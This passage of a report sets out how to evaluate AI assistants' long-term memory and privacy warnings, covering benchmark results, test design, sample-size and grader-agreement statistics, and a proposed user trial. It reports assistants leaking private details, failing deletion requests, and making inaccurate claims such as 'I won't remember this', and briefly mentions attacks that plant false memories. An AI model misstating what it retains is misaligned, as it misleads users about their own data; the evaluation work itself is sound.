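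Other benchmarks test related abilities. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 2,400 harmless requests, such as one for a quiet weekend plan, along with a history containing something sensitive. It scored how much each answer drew on that history without being asked, from 0 (not at all) to 100. The table adds results from HEAMS and PrivacyAlign, the dataset by Tamber and colleagues.

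| Ability | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping private details out of messages to other people | HEAMS, five memory systems | Between 58% and 72% of tasks revealed something private |
| Telling users what memory contains when they ask | HEAMS, same systems | 66% to 84% of the available marks |
| Deleting a detail on request | HEAMS, same systems | 0% to 47% of requests worked |
| Leaving sensitive history out of unrelated answers | HUSH-Bench | Scores of 9 to 27 for GPT-5.4-mini and 51 to 83 for three other models |
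| Sharing only what a task needs | PrivacyAlign | GPT-5.5 leaked something in 23% of replies and Claude Opus 4.7 in 34% |

These numbers don't directly describe commercial assistants. Goel and colleagues connected each memory system to the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, through a shared interface, and some of the systems had no way to act on a deletion request written in ordinary language.

A good score on these benchmarks is also weak evidence that an assistant warns users. An assistant that stored the diagnosis and never mentioned it again would do very well on HUSH-Bench, even though the user would never learn it had been stored. Restraint seems fairly easy to produce. When the researchers added one sentence telling the models to hold back, all four scored 0.3 or less with the memory system they tried it on.

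Adapting an older benchmark may take more work than it seems. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that much of the released CIMemories data has empty labels, and that many of its memories make sense only alongside others.

### Building an end-to-end test

The FORGETMENOT study by Jarin and colleagues is a good template. Testers start by inventing users with facts that an assistant couldn't guess. The study used GPT-2, an older language model, to check that its invented facts were hard to predict. "Bipolar disorder" is too common to be useful alone, but an unusual dose of lithium and an invented clinic would be distinctive. Testers should also ask the same questions in an account that never received these facts, where any right answers are guesses.

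Each disclosure then needs several versions. Fifteen topics, four memory settings, three languages and three conversation lengths make 540 combinations. HEAMS shows why the same words should appear under different settings. One of its tests uses 96 facts and 12 user rules, each forbidding the storage of one category of information. Every fact is forbidden under one rule and allowed under the other 11, so a system can't do well just by avoiding anything that looks sensitive.

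Each version also needs a harmless counterpart, such as the same email request without the medical details. In *Remembered as Brief*, an earlier chat with no sensitive remark raised the rate at which Gemini's later answers left out important information from 16% to 27%. When the chat included a passing remark about something like anxiety, the total increase was 14 percentage points, but the difference between the two chats was too small to distinguish from chance. Without the first chat for comparison, the whole increase could have been attributed to the remark. Similarly, a memory warning might appear because a conversation is long or emotional, regardless of what the user has disclosed.

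Some conversations should be long, with the user's disclosure in the second, twentieth or sixtieth message and harmless messages around it. Testers can then see whether the model detects a detail buried in a long chat, how long it takes to mention memory, and whether it keeps repeating the warning. They should change the memory setting halfway through a few of these conversations.

Testers have to run these tests in the app that people use. Jarin and colleagues automated a web browser because the companies' programming interfaces didn't include long-term memory. The tests ran for about 400 hours over two months. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their memory features during the study, and the researchers had to exclude Grok because of its bot detection. Because products change so quickly, testers should run matched versions in the same week and record the date, the settings, the full reply and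 any notice from the app.

Next, they find out what the system kept. They can use FORGETMENOT's three checks (the memory page, a general question and direct questions) and also set a task where the fact would be useful. They should do this after an hour, two days and a month, because background synthesis may take time. Some accounts should keep their chat history, unlike in FORGETMENOT's storage checks, because the warning "this may carry over" is true even if the assistant only finds the detail in an old chat.

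Asking an assistant what it remembers can contaminate later results. If a tester asks "Do you remember my lithium dose?", the assistant may store the fact that the user takes lithium. Using a separate copy of the account for each test date avoids this problem.

In another set of accounts, testers should follow the warning's advice exactly and then check the assistant's memory again. If the assistant says that deleting the chat will help, but the diagnosis is still in memory a month later, the warning gave bad advice even if its first sentence was true.

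Finally, they score each statement against what they found.

| What the assistant said | The detail turned up later | The detail didn't turn up |
|---|---|---|
| "I've saved this" | True, if it is in saved memory | Probably false |
| "I won't remember this" | False | Not disproved |
| "This may carry over" | Judge over many cases | Judge over many cases |
| Nothing | Missed disclosure | Probably right to stay silent |

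The company's policy would be a poor standard for judging whether a model's warnings are accurate, because a model that repeated OpenAI's old assurance about health details would have matched the policy but misinformed many users.

One column is stronger evidence than the other. Finding the detail proves that the system kept it, but failing to find it may mean only that nobody asked the right question. Outsiders can therefore show that a promise to forget was broken, but they can't fully confirm that it was kept. A company can check more thoroughly because it can search the memory store itself.

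A single case can't show whether "may" was a fair description. If the assistant said "may" 200 times and the detail turned up in 190 of those accounts, the warnings understated the risk. If it turned up in two, nearly all of them were needless.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a model misses a share *p* of sensitive disclosures. The chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

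*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If testers find no misses in 300 cases, they can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 harmless messages with no needless warnings. Each failure raises the number of cases they need.

| Failures found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
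|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

A good model can easily fail the strictest version of the test. With a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 messages without a false alarm. Testers should therefore plan for more cases and allow a few failures.

Given how current detectors perform, a model will probably miss some disclosures. If it missed 30 of 300, its true miss rate would probably be between about 7% and 14%. That estimate is precise enough for a company to judge whether the model is ready, but not to show that a small change in training helped.

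These figures apply only to the kinds of disclosure in the test. A model might catch every mention of an illness but miss every mention of a secret job search. Testers would need about 4,500 cases to show a miss rate below 1% for each of 15 topics, even if the model missed none. At the least, they should report the result for the worst topic as well as the average. Goel and colleagues do this for attacks that plant false memories. With one set of protections, their system resisted 85% of attacks overall but only 68% of the type it handled worst.

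### Why 3,000 messages may not be 3,000 cases

The formula requires independent cases, and messages in one conversation aren't independent because they share a user, a subject and a set of instructions. If the model mistakes a character in a novel for the user, it may give a false alarm in every chapter. If it has already warned the user once, it may not warn them again in that chat, so the later messages provide little evidence of how it would treat a new user.

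A standard correction divides the number of messages by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of messages per conversation and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). For conversations of 22 messages, about the average in the donated ChatGPT data, and an illustrative ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.1. So 3,000 messages would be worth only about 970 independent ones, and a perfect score would show a false-alarm rate below about 0.3%, not 0.1%.

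The same problem arises when a few invented users supply all the cases. FORGETMENOT checked memory over almost 62,000 turns, but for only two people. *HUSH-Bench* has 240 requests for each of its ten people, and it accounted for this by resampling whole people, rather than single answers, to estimate uncertainty. Resampling can't help when a test finds no failures, because every new sample also contains none. For a claim based on a perfect score, the safest approach is to use 300 different invented users and count one disclosure from each.

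### How far to trust a model as grader

Reading thousands of replies by hand is tedious, so testers usually have a language model grade them. Several projects have compared such graders with human graders, including *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with several participants; *PrivacyBench* (2025), which covers personalised assistants; and *CI-Work* (2026), which covers agents that handle company documents.

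| What the grader had to decide | Source | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply reveal a known fact about the user? | Jarin and colleagues | 99% of 500 replies |
| Does it leak a known secret? | *MuPPET* | 94% to 96% |
| Did the conversation fully reveal a known secret? | *PrivacyBench* | 93 of 100 conversations |
| Does it use sensitive history without being asked? | *HUSH-Bench* | 92% of 600 replies |
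| Does it use a particular piece of context? | *CI-Work* | 88% |
| Does a memory contain legally defined personal data? | *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* | 74% on average |

Graders are good at looking for a fact they already know and worse at deciding what counts as personal or sensitive. An end-to-end test can take advantage of this because the testers plant the disclosure themselves. The grader only has to check whether the reply mentions memory, what the reply claims about it, and whether the planted detail turned up later. People should still judge tone.

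A grader can also make one kind of mistake more often than the opposite kind. In 38 of the 43 disagreements in *CI-Work*, people saw that the agent had used something and the grader missed it. In *PrivacyBench*, the grader sometimes counted partial hints as complete leaks. A grader that tended to overlook memory warnings would report too many missed disclosures and too few false alarms.

High agreement can also be misleading when warnings are rare. Researchers often correct for luck with Cohen's kappa:

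κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

This explains the weak agreement on omissions that Tamber and colleagues found. Their annotators marked only 16.5% of replies, so they would have agreed about 72.5% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was 75.8%, which gives a kappa of 0.12. The problem is worse for memory warnings. If two graders each decided that 0.6% of messages needed a warning and agreed on 99% of all messages, kappa would still be about 0.16, and they would agree on just one in eleven of the messages that either one picked. Checking graders on a set with plenty of sensitive messages and reporting each type of error separately is better.

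Adding more graders may not help if they share the same bias. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that three OpenAI models agreed almost perfectly on how private a text was (0.98, where 1 is perfect), although people agreed much less with one another. Showing graders human examples is more useful. In Tamber and colleagues' study, four graders agreed more with one another about leaks when they saw people's labels and explanations, with average kappa, a measure of agreement, rising from 0.47 to 0.71.

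Even a very good grader isn't accurate enough to check a 0.1% limit on its own. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, it would make about 30 mistakes in 3,000, so a person has to read everything it flags. People should also read a random sample of what it passed, to see how many needless warnings it missed. If it caught only 90% of them, finding none in 3,000 messages would support a limit of about 0.11%.

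### A trial with real users

Invented users can't regret telling an assistant something. To find out whether people are better off, researchers working with a company could extend the earlier proposal for a randomised experiment to about three months and add a safer default. The four groups would get:

- memory as it is now, with no notice
- a notice from the app when the system stores something sensitive
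- a warning in the assistant's own words after a sensitive disclosure
- a safer default that leaves sensitive topics out of memory unless the user turns them on.

The closest existing study, the test of a privacy panel by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues, had only ten participants.

To measure understanding, researchers could ask participants to predict which details from their own chats the assistant would remember in a new conversation, then have them check. This is a better test than a quiz about settings, because someone can know where the memory switch is and still be surprised by what the assistant remembers. It also addresses a problem reported in *What should AI forget?*, where users often struggled because they couldn't see what memory was doing.

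At the end, participants would privately review their chats and memory entries and count the things they wished they hadn't shared and the things they wished the assistant hadn't kept. Everyone has to do this review, because otherwise the group with no notice might report few regrets only because they had never looked. The two counts should stay separate, because a safer default can reduce what the assistant keeps without changing what people tell it.

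Researchers also need to measure the help people received, because many of the sensitive disclosures described in *What should AI forget?* came from people who needed help, such as personal advice or emotional support. After randomly selected chats, the app could ask users whether the answer was useful, whether they held anything back, and whether they had to explain something again.

Attention to later warnings is harder to compare, because the four groups will have seen different numbers of them. In the final week, every group could receive the same notice about a real choice, such as how long the assistant keeps memories. The group that had seen no notices would show how people respond to their first one. If people who had received three months of warnings were much less likely than that group to remember what the notice said, the earlier warnings had probably made them pay less attention.

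The trial would have to be large. Suppose 20% of people with no notice regretted at least one disclosure, and a warning reduced this to 15%. Researchers would need about 900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 1,200 if they corrected for comparing three groups with the first. If the warning halved the rate to 10%, about 200 per group would be enough for a single comparison. The analysis should include everyone, even people who never saw a warning, because a warning about one subject may change what someone says about another.

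Getting consent is difficult because telling people that a study is about memory partly warns them. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues concealed their study's purpose until the end, but their students were handling invented documents. If participants will be sharing real secrets, researchers should explain at the start that the versions treat memory differently, and offer everyone help with deleting things afterwards. The group with no notice would then be more careful than ordinary users, so the trial would probably underestimate how much warnings help.

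The most useful comparison may be between the warnings and the safer default. If people have equally few regrets and get equally good help with either, the company should choose the default, because it interrupts them less.
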